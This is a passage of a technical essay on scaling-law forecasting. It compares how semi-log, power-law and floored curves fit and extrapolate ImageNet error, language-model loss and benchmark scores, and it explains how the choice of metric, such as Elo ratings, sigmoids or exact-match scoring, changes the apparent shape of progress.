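The power-law curve's lead of 16 units on ImageNet is weaker evidence for that curve than it looks. A regression includes an assumption about scatter as well as a curve, and most of the lead probably comes from the scatter assumption. *On the use of log-transformation versus nonlinear regression* (Packard, 2014), a review of how biologists fit power laws, explains that a straight line fitted to logarithms becomes a power law with multiplicative scatter when converted back to the original units.

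On ImageNet, the typical deviation from the curve under the power-law regression is therefore about 12% of a model's error rate, which is 3.6 points at an error of 30% but only 1.2 points at 10%. Under the semi-log regression, it is 2.5 points at both. If results scatter less as models improve, the power-law regression gains likelihood even where the two curves coincide. A few unusually poor models could have a similar effect, because a large deviation at a high error rate lowers the likelihood more on the linear scale than on the logarithmic one.

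A rough calculation shows how little the curves themselves can contribute. Suppose that the true curve is a power law with the 2022 slope, centred on an error of 17.4%, and that models are evenly spread along the log-compute axis. An analyst who fits a semi-log line to them will get a line that stays very close to the true curve unless the range of compute is wide:

| Range of compute | Typical gap between the curves | Models needed to tell them apart |
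|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 0.09 points | 2,900 |
| 10,000-fold | 0.4 points | 180 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 0.8 points | 35 |

In the last column, the scatter around either curve is assumed to be 2.5 points, and the two forms count as distinguishable when the expected difference in log-likelihood reaches 2. The gap between the curves grows with the square of the compute range, measured in powers of ten, so the number of models needed falls with the fourth power of that range. Doubling the range from two powers of ten to four therefore helps as much as collecting sixteen times as many models.

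The compute used by the 80 ImageNet models has a standard deviation of about one power of ten, a figure that also follows from the published standard errors. With that spread, the difference in shape between the curves should account for only about one of the 16 units. The rest would have to come from the scatter, or from departures that neither curve describes. Someone with the original data could check this by fitting each curve with each kind of scatter, four regressions in all. Until then, the ImageNet comparison supports the power-law regression's curve and scatter taken together, but it is weak evidence about the shape of the curve, which determines the forecast.

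A simpler objection to the semi-log form is that it predicts negative error rates for distant targets. Box and Cox advise analysts who want a model to hold over a wide range to choose one that behaves properly at the extremes. The power law and the reciprocal-log form both meet that standard.

### Predicting the models left out of the fit

A forecaster needs the curve to be right beyond the data. A more direct test of this is to hold out the models with the most compute, fit each form to the rest, and see which form predicts the held-out models more accurately. R² and likelihood give most of their weight to the middle of the data, where the forms agree, whereas the held-out models are at the end where the forms begin to separate. The test also avoids the problem with R², as long as the forecaster converts all the predictions to the same units before measuring their errors.

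Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, showed that the best fit and the best prediction can be quite different. They trained an image model on subsets of a private Google collection of 300 million pictures, and then measured its error on ImageNet when it had only ten labelled examples of each class. Their horizontal axis was the number of training images the model had seen, which is proportional to compute for a model of fixed size. They used a power law with a floor:

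error = floor + β × x^c

On runs of up to 500 million images, exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 gave curves that largely overlapped. An exponent of −0.24 fit those runs best, but −0.40 best predicted runs of one to two billion images. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes 18 times as many images at −0.24, but fewer than six times as many at −0.40.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concluded that researchers should validate scaling laws by their extrapolation error instead of just reporting the best-fitting parameters. They compared four forms across image classification, translation and language tasks, fitting each one to the lower half of the range and testing it on the upper half. Their own form, an S-shaped curve that becomes a power law at large scale, was the most accurate overall. But their tests only doubled the range, a very short extrapolation compared with the one needed to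 reach 1% error on ImageNet.

Many researchers still don't compare forms. According to the survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), most papers on scaling laws fit some kind of power law, and researchers may choose the specific form based on intuition, earlier results, existing code or the available data.

Researchers who do test the form often judge it by its error on data held out from the fit. The closest case to the ImageNet question is *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025), which relates compute to the ImageNet error of models trained on images paired with text. The researchers fitted curves to models below a compute threshold and predicted the error of those above it. A power law with a term for irreducible error consistently predicted these better than one without. None of the three forms in the Thompson study has such a term, so comparing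 them can't show whether one is needed. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also ranks functional forms by their error on held-out points, measured in logarithms so that the same percentage error counts equally at every level.

The choice of which models to hold out matters. A common method, random cross-validation, splits the data into five parts at random and predicts each part from the other four. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this mostly tests interpolation, because the fit has already used runs on either side of every held-out run. The researchers therefore also hold out the runs with the most compute, and report the fit to the whole dataset only for completeness.

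An average over the held-out runs can also hide where a form fails. *Skaling* (2026) refitted several formulas for language-model loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to low-compute training runs and used them to predict 112 high-compute ones. Its new formula had an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of the error of the widely used Chinchilla formula, which adds one power law in model size to another in training data. But Chinchilla did worst on the runs with a near-optimal balance of model size and data, where its error was 3.5%. On those runs, a simple power law fitted separately to each ratio of data to model size had a slightly lower error than the new formula (0.77% versus 0.88%). A forecaster who cares about well-balanced runs would therefore rank the formulas differently from one who looks only at the average.

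Thompson and colleagues' data would be a harder test than any of these, because models from different years used different methods. The largest models also tend to be the newest, so a form with the right shape could still mispredict their performance because training methods had improved. With the 2022 coefficients, the semi-log and power-law predictions stay within half a percentage point of each other up to 1,000 times AlexNet's operations. They differ by 1.1 points at 10,000 times, 2.5 points at 100,000 times and 4.3 points at a million times. A few results at the top of that range would therefore help a forecaster choose between the two forms more than dozens at the bottom.

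Forecasts can differ widely even when they use the same form of curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied Chinchilla-type formulas, which researchers usually fit by starting a search from many points and keeping the best answer. On an artificial dataset, they found two sets of parameters whose fitting loss was within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the compute of the largest run in the data, the two fits differed 75-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss. On four real datasets, this difference was between 14-fold and 146-fold among fits at least as good as the one the standard search had returned. Part of the difference came from poor searching, since the standard fits had fitting losses 2% to 180% above the minimum. But a better search would not remove the problem, because both fits to the artificial dataset were already close to the minimum.

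Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend that forecasts account for every fit that is nearly as good as the best one, and they offer an algorithm that finds the full range of predictions such fits can make. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that analysts should plot the residuals, because a pattern in them can mean that the formula has missed something. It recommends whichever law best predicts held-out runs "at the scale where decisions will actually be made". A developer planning a run ten times larger than the last can apply that test, but it can't be applied to a forecast of 1% error on ImageNet. On the 2022 power law, reaching that error takes about 10^10 times as much compute as the best model of the time used, so no held-out model comes close to the required scale. Thompson and colleagues had good reason to publish projections from two forms, since their 13 ImageNet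 models gave no basis for dropping either.

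## Does theory say which form to expect?

The ImageNet data are not enough to determine the shape of the curve, and neither is theory. ImageNet measures classification error, and theory is consistent with almost any curve for it, from an exponential fall in error to progress slower than any power law. Theory gives more guidance on the loss of language models, where it favours a power law that levels off at a floor.

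### The fourth-power bound

Thompson and colleagues have a short argument that compute should grow at least as the fourth power of performance. Performance here is 1 divided by the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of a model's numerical predictions, rather than 1 divided by a classification error rate. The argument has three steps:

1. Deep networks often have more parameters than training examples, which researchers call overparameterization. For this to stay true, the number of parameters has to grow at least in proportion to the number of examples, n.
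2. The cost of training is proportional to parameters times examples, so compute grows at least as n².
3. RMSE falls at best as 1/√n, so n has to grow at least as the square of performance, p².

Substituting the third step into the second gives

C ≥ k × (p²)² = k × p⁴

where k is an unknown constant. Halving the RMSE therefore takes at least four times the examples, four times the parameters and 16 times the compute. The 2020 version wrote this result with a capital O, the usual sign for an upper limit, and the revision corrected it to Ω, the sign for a lower one.

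Thompson and colleagues use ordinary linear regression to show why flexible models need so much data and computing. RMSE scales as √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. A model with 1,000 times as many parameters needs 1,000 times as many observations to reach the same error, and so a million times the computing. In their simulation, only 10 of 1,000 candidate variables mattered. A model with just those 10 needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while one with all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularization, which penalises the model for using many variables, cut the 1,500 to 175. It saved much less computing, because the model still had to estimate 1,000 parameters.

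### Where the bound can fail

The argument only needs parameters and data to grow in proportion, so it can hold even for models that are not overparameterized. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that the two should grow in proportion. Chinchilla, the language model trained to test that paper's scaling formula, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Language models thus have fewer parameters than data points, whereas NoisyStudent, the best ImageNet model when the 2020 version appeared, had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million images.

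A more serious problem is the switch from RMSE to classification error. In a footnote to the 2020 version, Thompson and colleagues connect the two by writing each label as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the correct class. The squared distance from the truth is then 2 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so the mean squared error is twice the error rate. But this makes the error rate proportional to the square of the RMSE. If RMSE falls as 1/√n, the error rate falls as 1/n, and the bound becomes the second power of 1/error instead of the fourth. The revision extends the fourth-power result to any smooth loss that averages over data points, but top-1 error isn't smooth, since each image counts as either 0 or 1.

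Learning theory gives both exponents for classification. If a perfect classifier exists, the best error rate an algorithm can guarantee falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, *A Theory of Universal Learning*, 2020). Because training compute grows as n², this gives a bound in which compute grows as the second power of 1/error. If some labels are noisy, the guarantee weakens to 1/√n (Hanneke and Moran, *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, 2026). This gives the fourth power again, but only for the part of the error above the lowest achievable level.

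All of these rates are also worst cases. They describe what an algorithm can guarantee for every possible source of data. A particular source, such as photographs of everyday objects, may be easier, so ImageNet models could do better than the bound.

Even where the bound holds, it allows any power law with an exponent of four or more, including the measured ImageNet exponents of about 9 to 12, as well as the reciprocal-log form, so it doesn't predict a particular curve. Thompson and colleagues thought the gap between four and the measured exponents suggested that large improvements might be possible. They also wrote that compute might have to grow exponentially, as it has in weather prediction, but this is an analogy, not a derivation. The bound does contradict the semi-log form, because that curve reaches zero error with a finite amount of compute. On the 2022 semi-log line, the local exponent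 drops below four once the error is under about 5.7%, and below two at about 2.9%.

### From a loss formula to a power law in compute

For language models there is a more specific route to a power law. It starts from their loss, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted the Chinchilla formula,

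L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. (Here a and b are exponents, not the intercept and slope of a regression line.) E is the irreducible loss, which remains because even a perfect predictor can't know which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of training it on finite data.

A developer with a fixed budget C ≈ 6ND has to choose between a larger model and more data. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves a formula in N alone:

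L − E = A × N^(−a) + B × (6N/C)^b

Setting its derivative with respect to N to zero gives, after multiplying through by N,

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

At the best allocation, the two terms therefore keep a fixed ratio. Solving for N and D shows how each grows with the budget:

N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

Putting either one back into its own term gives the same power of C, so the loss at the best allocation is

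L = E + K × C^(−s), where s = ab/(a + b)

This is a power law in compute for the part of the loss above the floor. Its scaling exponent, in the sense of C ∝ (1/(L − E))^α, is

α = 1/s = 1/a + 1/b

Hoffmann and colleagues note that theory would suggest a = 1/2 for simple two-layer networks and a limit of b = 1/2 for the training method. If both are 1/2, then α = 4, which gives the same fourth-power bound without assuming overparameterization.

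The fitted exponents are lower than 1/2, and the original ones contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and found that the original formula fitted them badly. The original search for the best parameters had stopped too early, because the code averaged the errors over the models when it should have summed them. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) made a separate fit for C4, a collection of web text, with a and b forced to be equal. More recently, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data with both exponents fixed at 1/3, for theoretical reasons. The last two columns here follow from the exponents:

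| Source of the exponents | a | b | Floor E | α | Compute factor to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limits | 0.5 | 0.5 | | 4 | 16 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.69 | 6.5 | 88 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.82 | 5.6 | 49 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 1.87 | 5.7 | 51 |
| Liu and Gore | 0.333 | 0.333 | | 6 | 64 |

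The three later rows agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since all draw on the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues. The formula is also only approximate. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in the frontier of best results, so small and large models led to different projections. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on held-out runs and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

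### What the floor does to a target

Leaving out E can make an impossible target look affordable. With the coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, the best loss at each budget is

L = 1.817 + 2,700 × C^(−0.178)

Suppose that a forecaster knows only the results between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, where this curve falls from 2.55 to 2.14, and draws a plain power law through those two points. The two curves differ by at most about 1.5% within that range, which would be hard to see on a plot. Beyond it they require very different amounts of compute:

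| Target loss | Plain power law (FLOP) | Power law with a floor (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^23 |
| 1.9 | 2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 1.85 | 5 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^27 |
| 1.7 | 4 × 10^24 | Impossible |

Under the plain power law, reaching a loss of 1.7 would take less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The other curve has a floor above 1.7, so no amount of compute would be enough.

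The floor itself is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give the floor, E, a standard error of 0.03, so the target of 1.85 is only about one standard error above it. With the original coefficients, the floor is 1.693, so a loss of 1.7 is possible in principle but would take about 5 × 10^33 FLOP.

A floor also makes the power law more pessimistic than the exponential reciprocal-log curve when the loss is close to that floor. If the forecaster treats 1/L as performance, the local exponent on the power-law curve above is about 37 at 10^22 FLOP and 77 at 10^24, and it grows without limit as the loss approaches 1.817. The reciprocal-log curve's exponent becomes infinite only at zero error.

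Classification benchmarks can have floors too. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (*Beyond neural scaling laws*, 2022) trained image models on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and subtracted a constant error of 1.1% to make the power law easier to see. If that estimate is right, more data of the same kind would never get those models to 1% error. Thompson and colleagues projected the cost of 1% error on ImageNet with curves that have no floor, so if ImageNet has a floor above 1%, both of their figures are too low.

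### Why would loss follow a power law?

The Chinchilla formula assumes power laws in model size and data, so the derivation above only carries that assumption over to compute. Several recent papers propose explanations for these power laws.

One explanation starts from the statistics of language. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, begin with the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly correlated. They take the strength of the correlation between tokens n positions apart to fall as n^(−β). With P training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√P, so a model can only detect correlations stronger than that. The longest useful context therefore grows as

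n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

A longer context makes the next token easier to predict. If the uncertainty that remains falls towards its floor as n^(−γ), the loss above the floor falls as

P^(−γ/(2β))

Both β and γ can be measured from text, though Cagnetta and colleagues had to use trained models to estimate γ. The predicted exponents matched the learning curves of small language models on a collection of children's stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The derivation assumes that models quickly learn to use whatever context is within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

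*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling law from Zipf's law, which describes how steeply word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. Under further assumptions, Zipf's law implies that a text's vocabulary and information content both grow as powers of its length, and that this growth leads to a power law for loss when data, parameters and compute are limited.

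Liu and Gore argue that the exponents depend little on the data. In their account, loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Loss also falls in inverse proportion to the network's width, because the network packs more concepts into its internal representation than there are dimensions, and to its depth, because the layers average out one another's errors. The number of parameters, N, is proportional to width squared times depth. When width and depth grow together, each grows as the cube root of N, so the loss above the floor falls as N^(−1/3). With the same exponent for data, α is 6.

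Some evidence supports this view. Cagnetta and colleagues mention experiments in which power laws appeared for models trained on random walks through graphs, with no explicit power law in the data. Liu and Gore present their theory as a hypothesis that needs more testing. A good fit with exponents of 1/3 is weak support for it, since the freely fitted values were already close to 1/3.

Both camps expect a power law above a floor, but they disagree about whether its exponents are fixed or depend on the data. If they are fixed, a better architecture or dataset divides the required compute by the same factor at every target. If they depend on the data, a better dataset could also make the curve steeper, in which case that factor would grow as the target became more ambitious.

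### When error falls exponentially

In some conditions, error falls exponentially as training data grows, so each halving of the error takes only a fixed number of extra examples. "Exponential" is therefore good news here, though it is bad news in the Thompson projections.

Bousquet and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose that a learner has a list of 1,000 possible rules, one of which is perfect, while every other rule is wrong at least 5% of the time. The learner picks any rule that agrees with all the training examples. A bad rule survives n examples with a probability of at most 0.95^n, so the chance that any bad rule survives is at most

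1,000 × 0.95^n

This is 3.5% after 200 examples and 0.02% after 300. The worst-case rate of 1/n is slower because the hardest source of data can be different for each n. A real learner learns from one source, and its error on that source can fall exponentially even though no single exponential curve bounds the error for all sources.

Bousquet and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases, the best learner's error can fall at only three rates when a perfect classifier exists: exponentially, as 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. The rate depends on the set of rules that the learner must consider. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extended this result to problems with any fixed number of labels, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet. With noisy labels, Hanneke and Moran found four rates for the error above the best achievable level: exponential, nearly exponential, slightly faster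 than 1/√n, and arbitrarily slow.

The compute required varies just as widely. If error falls exponentially from 100% and training compute grows as the square of the amount of data, going from 10% error to 1% takes twice the data and four times the compute. Under a fourth-power law, it would take 10,000 times the compute. The arbitrarily slow rates include the reciprocal-log form, in which error falls roughly as 1/log C. Theory therefore allows the most pessimistic curve in the Thompson study but gives no reason to expect it. The theorems are about the best possible learning algorithm and don't establish which rate applies to a deep network trained on photographs.

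Sorscher and colleagues looked for exponential progress in practice by choosing the training data more carefully. Random examples become less informative as the dataset grows, because most repeat what the model has already learned. In a simple model of learning that they could solve mathematically, training on random data reduced error only as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. They then trained a rough preliminary model, used it to rank the examples by difficulty, and kept only the hardest. Keeping a fixed share helped at first, but error eventually fell as 1/n again. When they kept a smaller share as the starting collection grew, error fell at least exponentially with the number of examples kept.

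This depends on a very good ranking. If the preliminary model's decision boundary was 10 degrees off the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large collection brought no further gain, and error followed a power law again. At 20 degrees the limit was 46%. On real image collections, including ImageNet, error did fall faster than a power law over the range tested. But even with the best rankings, only about 20% of ImageNet could be discarded without hurting accuracy, perhaps because its creators had already filtered out many uninformative pictures.

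The exponential curve also counts only the examples kept after selection. All the examples still have to be collected and ranked, so part of the work grows with the size of the original collection. A forecast of total compute would have to include that part, and could show progress well short of exponential even with a perfect ranking.

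## How far does the form depend on the way performance is measured?

Theory is most informative about loss, but forecasters usually care about other measures, such as test scores or chess ratings. Whether a relationship looks exponential or polynomial can depend on the measure, and sometimes both labels correctly describe the same fitted line.

### Five domains on two scales

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Apart from protein folding, their "computing power" is the speed of the machines that run the programs, not training compute. For chess, it is the number of positions a program examines per second. In each domain they regressed performance on the logarithm of computing power, and then regressed the logarithm of performance on it as well:

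| Domain | Measure of performance | Observations | Change per tenfold computing power | R², semi-log | R², power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | +242 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | +246 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error (°F) | 22 | −0.33 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Protein folding | GDT_TS (0 to 100) | 5 | +6.7 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Drilling success rate | 33 | +43 points | 0.85 | 0.78 |

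An Elo rating measures a player's strength from results against other players, and GDT_TS measures how closely a predicted protein structure matches the real one. Thompson, Ge and Manso concluded from the semi-log fits that linear improvements take exponentially more computing power, whereas economists typically assume a power law.

The second set of fits gives that conclusion mixed support. The semi-log form has the higher R² in chess, weather and oil, while the power law has the higher R² in Go and, barely, in protein folding. As with ImageNet, the two forms' R² values are shares of different totals, so they aren't directly comparable. Converting the power-law misses back to the original units doesn't change the order in chess, Go or oil, though this again relies on rounded coefficients. A chess program's typical distance from the line is 180 points for the semi-log form and roughly 290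 for the power law. In Go, the typical distance is about 400 points for the semi-log form and 320 for the power law. The weather figures are too heavily rounded for this comparison, and the five protein models are too few.

In 2017, weather forecasts of the temperature three days ahead had an average error of 3.0 degrees. Halving that error would take about 35,000 times as much computing power on the semi-log line and 300 million times as much on the power law, although their R² values differ by only 0.02. The semi-log line also reaches zero error at about 10^15 gigaflops, where the power law still has an error of 1.5 degrees. The semi-log line for proteins has a similar problem, since it reaches the maximum score of 100 at about 50 times the largest compute in the data.

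The oil result needs the most caution. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that growth would have raised its success rate by nearly 230 points. The regression can fit this only because it also estimates that drilling became harder by 14 points a year, or about 290 points over the period. Computing power and difficulty rose together, so the estimate depends on separating two large effects that mostly cancel out.

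### Elo ratings and the odds of winning

The chess result is exponential in Elo but polynomial in the odds of winning. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Dividing this by the expected shortfall from a perfect score gives the odds:

odds = 10^(d/400)

A rating is therefore a logarithm of odds, with 400 points for each factor of ten. If ten times the computing power adds 242 points, it multiplies the odds against any fixed opponent by 10^(242/400), or about 4. The same step applies at every level of computing power, so

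odds ∝ (computing power)^0.6

This is a power law. Doubling the odds takes about 3.1 times the computing power, however strong the program already is. A program that starts level with its opponent would have an expected score of 80% with ten times the computing power, 94% with a hundred times and 98.5% with a thousand times.

The R² is 0.88 under either description, because dividing every rating by 400 doesn't change how well a line fits. Given the statistical uncertainty in the slope, the exponent is between about 0.5 and 0.7. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, had planned on 200 rating points per tenfold increase in speed, which gives an exponent of 0.5.

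The power-law fit in the table is a different curve, because it takes the logarithm of the rating itself. Its exponent of 0.05 means that ten times the computing power raises a rating by about 12%, which is 180 points for a program rated 1,500 and 430 for one rated 3,500. This percentage has no natural interpretation, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave all the predicted game results unchanged but would change the fitted exponent and its R².

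The power law's better fit in Go still suggests that ratings rose faster than a straight line among the programs with the most computing power, or that weak programs' ratings scattered less. Converting ratings to odds is less safe in Go than in chess. Thompson, Ge and Manso inferred the programs' ranks from their opponents and handicaps, then turned the ranks into ratings with the European Go Federation's table. The chess formula may not hold for ratings made this way.

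### Why a sigmoid looks like both

Benchmark scores can be treated in the same way. Let q be the share of questions a model answers correctly, and suppose that it follows a sigmoid in log compute with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1:

q = 1 / (1 + (C₅₀/C)^r)

C₅₀ is the compute at which the model gets half the questions right, and r sets how steep the curve is. Rearranging gives

q / (1 − q) = (C/C₅₀)^r

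so the odds of a right answer follow a power law in compute. The curve looks different in each part of its range:

- Near the floor, the score is roughly (C/C₅₀)^r. It multiplies by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute, but on an ordinary axis it looks flat and then takes off.
- Around the middle, the score rises almost in a straight line with log compute, as in the semi-log form.
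- Near the ceiling, the error is roughly (C₅₀/C)^r, which is the power-law form with a scaling exponent of 1/r.

Suppose that r is 0.5 and that compute is measured in units of C₅₀. A forecaster sees only models between 0.1 and 10 units, whose errors run from 76% down to 24%, and draws each of the three curves from the Thompson deep-learning study through those two endpoints. The table shows the resulting error rates:

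| Compute | Odds of a right answer | Sigmoid (true) | Semi-log | Power law | Reciprocal-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% | Below zero | 14% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3% | Below zero | 8% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | Below zero | 4% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Below zero | 1.4% | 9% |

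Between the two endpoints, the semi-log line stays within about one percentage point of the true values, so it would easily fit best. Beyond them, it fails almost immediately. Reaching an error of 1% actually takes about 9,800 units of compute, but the semi-log line predicts 77, the power law 3.3 million and the reciprocal-log curve about 10^68.

The power law is too pessimistic here because the sigmoid's local scaling exponent, 1/(r × q), falls as the score rises, from 4 when the model gets half the questions right towards 2 near the ceiling. A power law fitted to mid-range scores therefore has too high an exponent for later improvements. If scores really follow a sigmoid with a ceiling of 1, the best models should improve faster than such a fit predicts.

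A sigmoid has its own weaknesses as a forecasting tool. Its floor is rarely 0 on multiple-choice tests, since guessing among four options gives 25%. Wrong or ambiguous questions can also put the ceiling below 1, and the gap acts as an irreducible error. The standard sigmoid approaches its ceiling in the same way as it leaves its floor, but there is no general reason for benchmark scores to be symmetrical. Low scores also tell us very little about the ceiling. In the lower tail, a score is approximately the ceiling times (C/C₅₀)^r, so a low ceiling with a nearby midpoint gives almost the same scores as a high ceiling with a distant one.

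### Language-model benchmarks

Early studies of language models found that benchmark scores are roughly sigmoidal in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites Owen (2024) for this finding and for the warning that forecasts are especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the benchmark accuracy of its Llama 3 models in two steps. Meta first related training compute to the log-likelihood of the correct answers, then used a sigmoid to convert log-likelihood into accuracy. The second step included older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small experimental models and so gave the sigmoid more points in the range needed for the forecast.

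Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the intermediate step. They fitted accuracy directly to compute with

−ln q = A / C^α

after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as 0. (This α is an exponent on compute, so the scaling exponent is 1/α.) A plain power law for accuracy would have been concave everywhere, whereas on some benchmarks the scores first accelerated and then slowed down. The formula above gives an S-shape, but a lopsided one that is steepest at a score of about 37%. Near the ceiling, −ln q is almost equal to the error rate, so the curve becomes a power law in error.

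Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. On the larger runs held out from the fit, their formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 2.7% for a more flexible six-parameter curve and more than 6% for two versions of the two-step method. The flexible curve had the highest R² on the runs used for fitting, 0.993 against 0.986, so again the curve with the best fit did not give the best forecast. They attribute the two-step method's poor results to errors in the first step that grow in the second.

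Taken literally, the fitted values listed in their paper for A and α would put every model's score at 100%. The values make sense if the columns actually contain e^(−α) and ln A, in which case the exponent α ranges from 0.13 to 0.37. On that reading, halving a small error takes about 6 times as much compute on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and more than 200 times as much on WebQS, a set of factual questions. These figures assume that a model can eventually answer every question correctly.

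When the researchers estimated the ceiling from the data, it stayed at 100% on seven benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage, the ceiling fell to 91%, and the average error on held-out runs fell from 3.0 percentage points to 0.8. On WebQS, the fitted ceiling was 51%, which Krajewski and colleagues consider unlikely to be right, but it still reduced the held-out error from 1.7 points to 0.3. A wrong ceiling can therefore improve short-range predictions while ruling out scores that larger models may well reach.

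Combining many benchmarks gets around the floor and ceiling of any single one. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumed that

log odds of a right answer = slope × (capability − difficulty)

where the logarithm is natural. It resembles an Elo system in which models play against benchmarks. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can answer one can probably answer most of them, and the curve is steep.

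The estimated capabilities rose roughly in a straight line with log compute. Within three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, capability rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Putting that into the formula gives

odds ∝ C^(0.168 × slope)

so the Index, too, is exponential in capability and polynomial in odds. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the slope is 1 by definition. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by only about 1.5, and halving a small error takes about 60 times the compute. The three families gave values from 0.12 to 0.20, which changes that factor to anything from 32 to more than 300.

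The straight line is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the sigmoid defines the units of capability. A different S-shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, which could bend the line. Ho and colleagues also think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models' scores on them are still in the flat part of the curve. Sigmoids have proved useful for frontiers as well as averages, and Zhang and colleagues fit one to the best scores attainable at each level of compute.

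### Jumps that depend on the metric

Some scores seem to stay near zero as models grow and then rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it but larger ones have it, and says that extrapolating from the smaller models is therefore not enough to predict it. If this is common, forecasters can't rely on any smooth curve fitted to current scores to predict future abilities.

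Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as a power law. Its chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss). If an answer has L tokens, all of which must be right, and the chances are independent, then

accuracy = e^(−L × loss)

In an invented example, the loss is C^(−0.3), where C is compute. As compute rises from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000 units, accuracy on a single token rises from 37% to 61%, 78% and 88%, while accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 0.7% to 8%, 28% and 53%. A model with a true accuracy of 0.7% scores zero on a 100-question test about half the time, so it can appear to have no ability at all.

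If loss follows a power law, this is the formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark accuracy, with A multiplied by L. Plotted against log compute, the longer answer moves the whole S-curve to the right without making it steeper. In this example the shift is a factor of 5^(1/0.3), or about 200, which leaves the smaller models in the flat lower tail.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped on the longer answers, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only if the whole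 answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

A hard threshold can change the curve even more than a long answer does. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of an underlying score that rises linearly with the log of scale, while the benchmark records only whether the score exceeds a cutoff. The benchmark result then jumps from 0 to 1. A forecaster who could see the underlying score would have plenty of warning of the jump.

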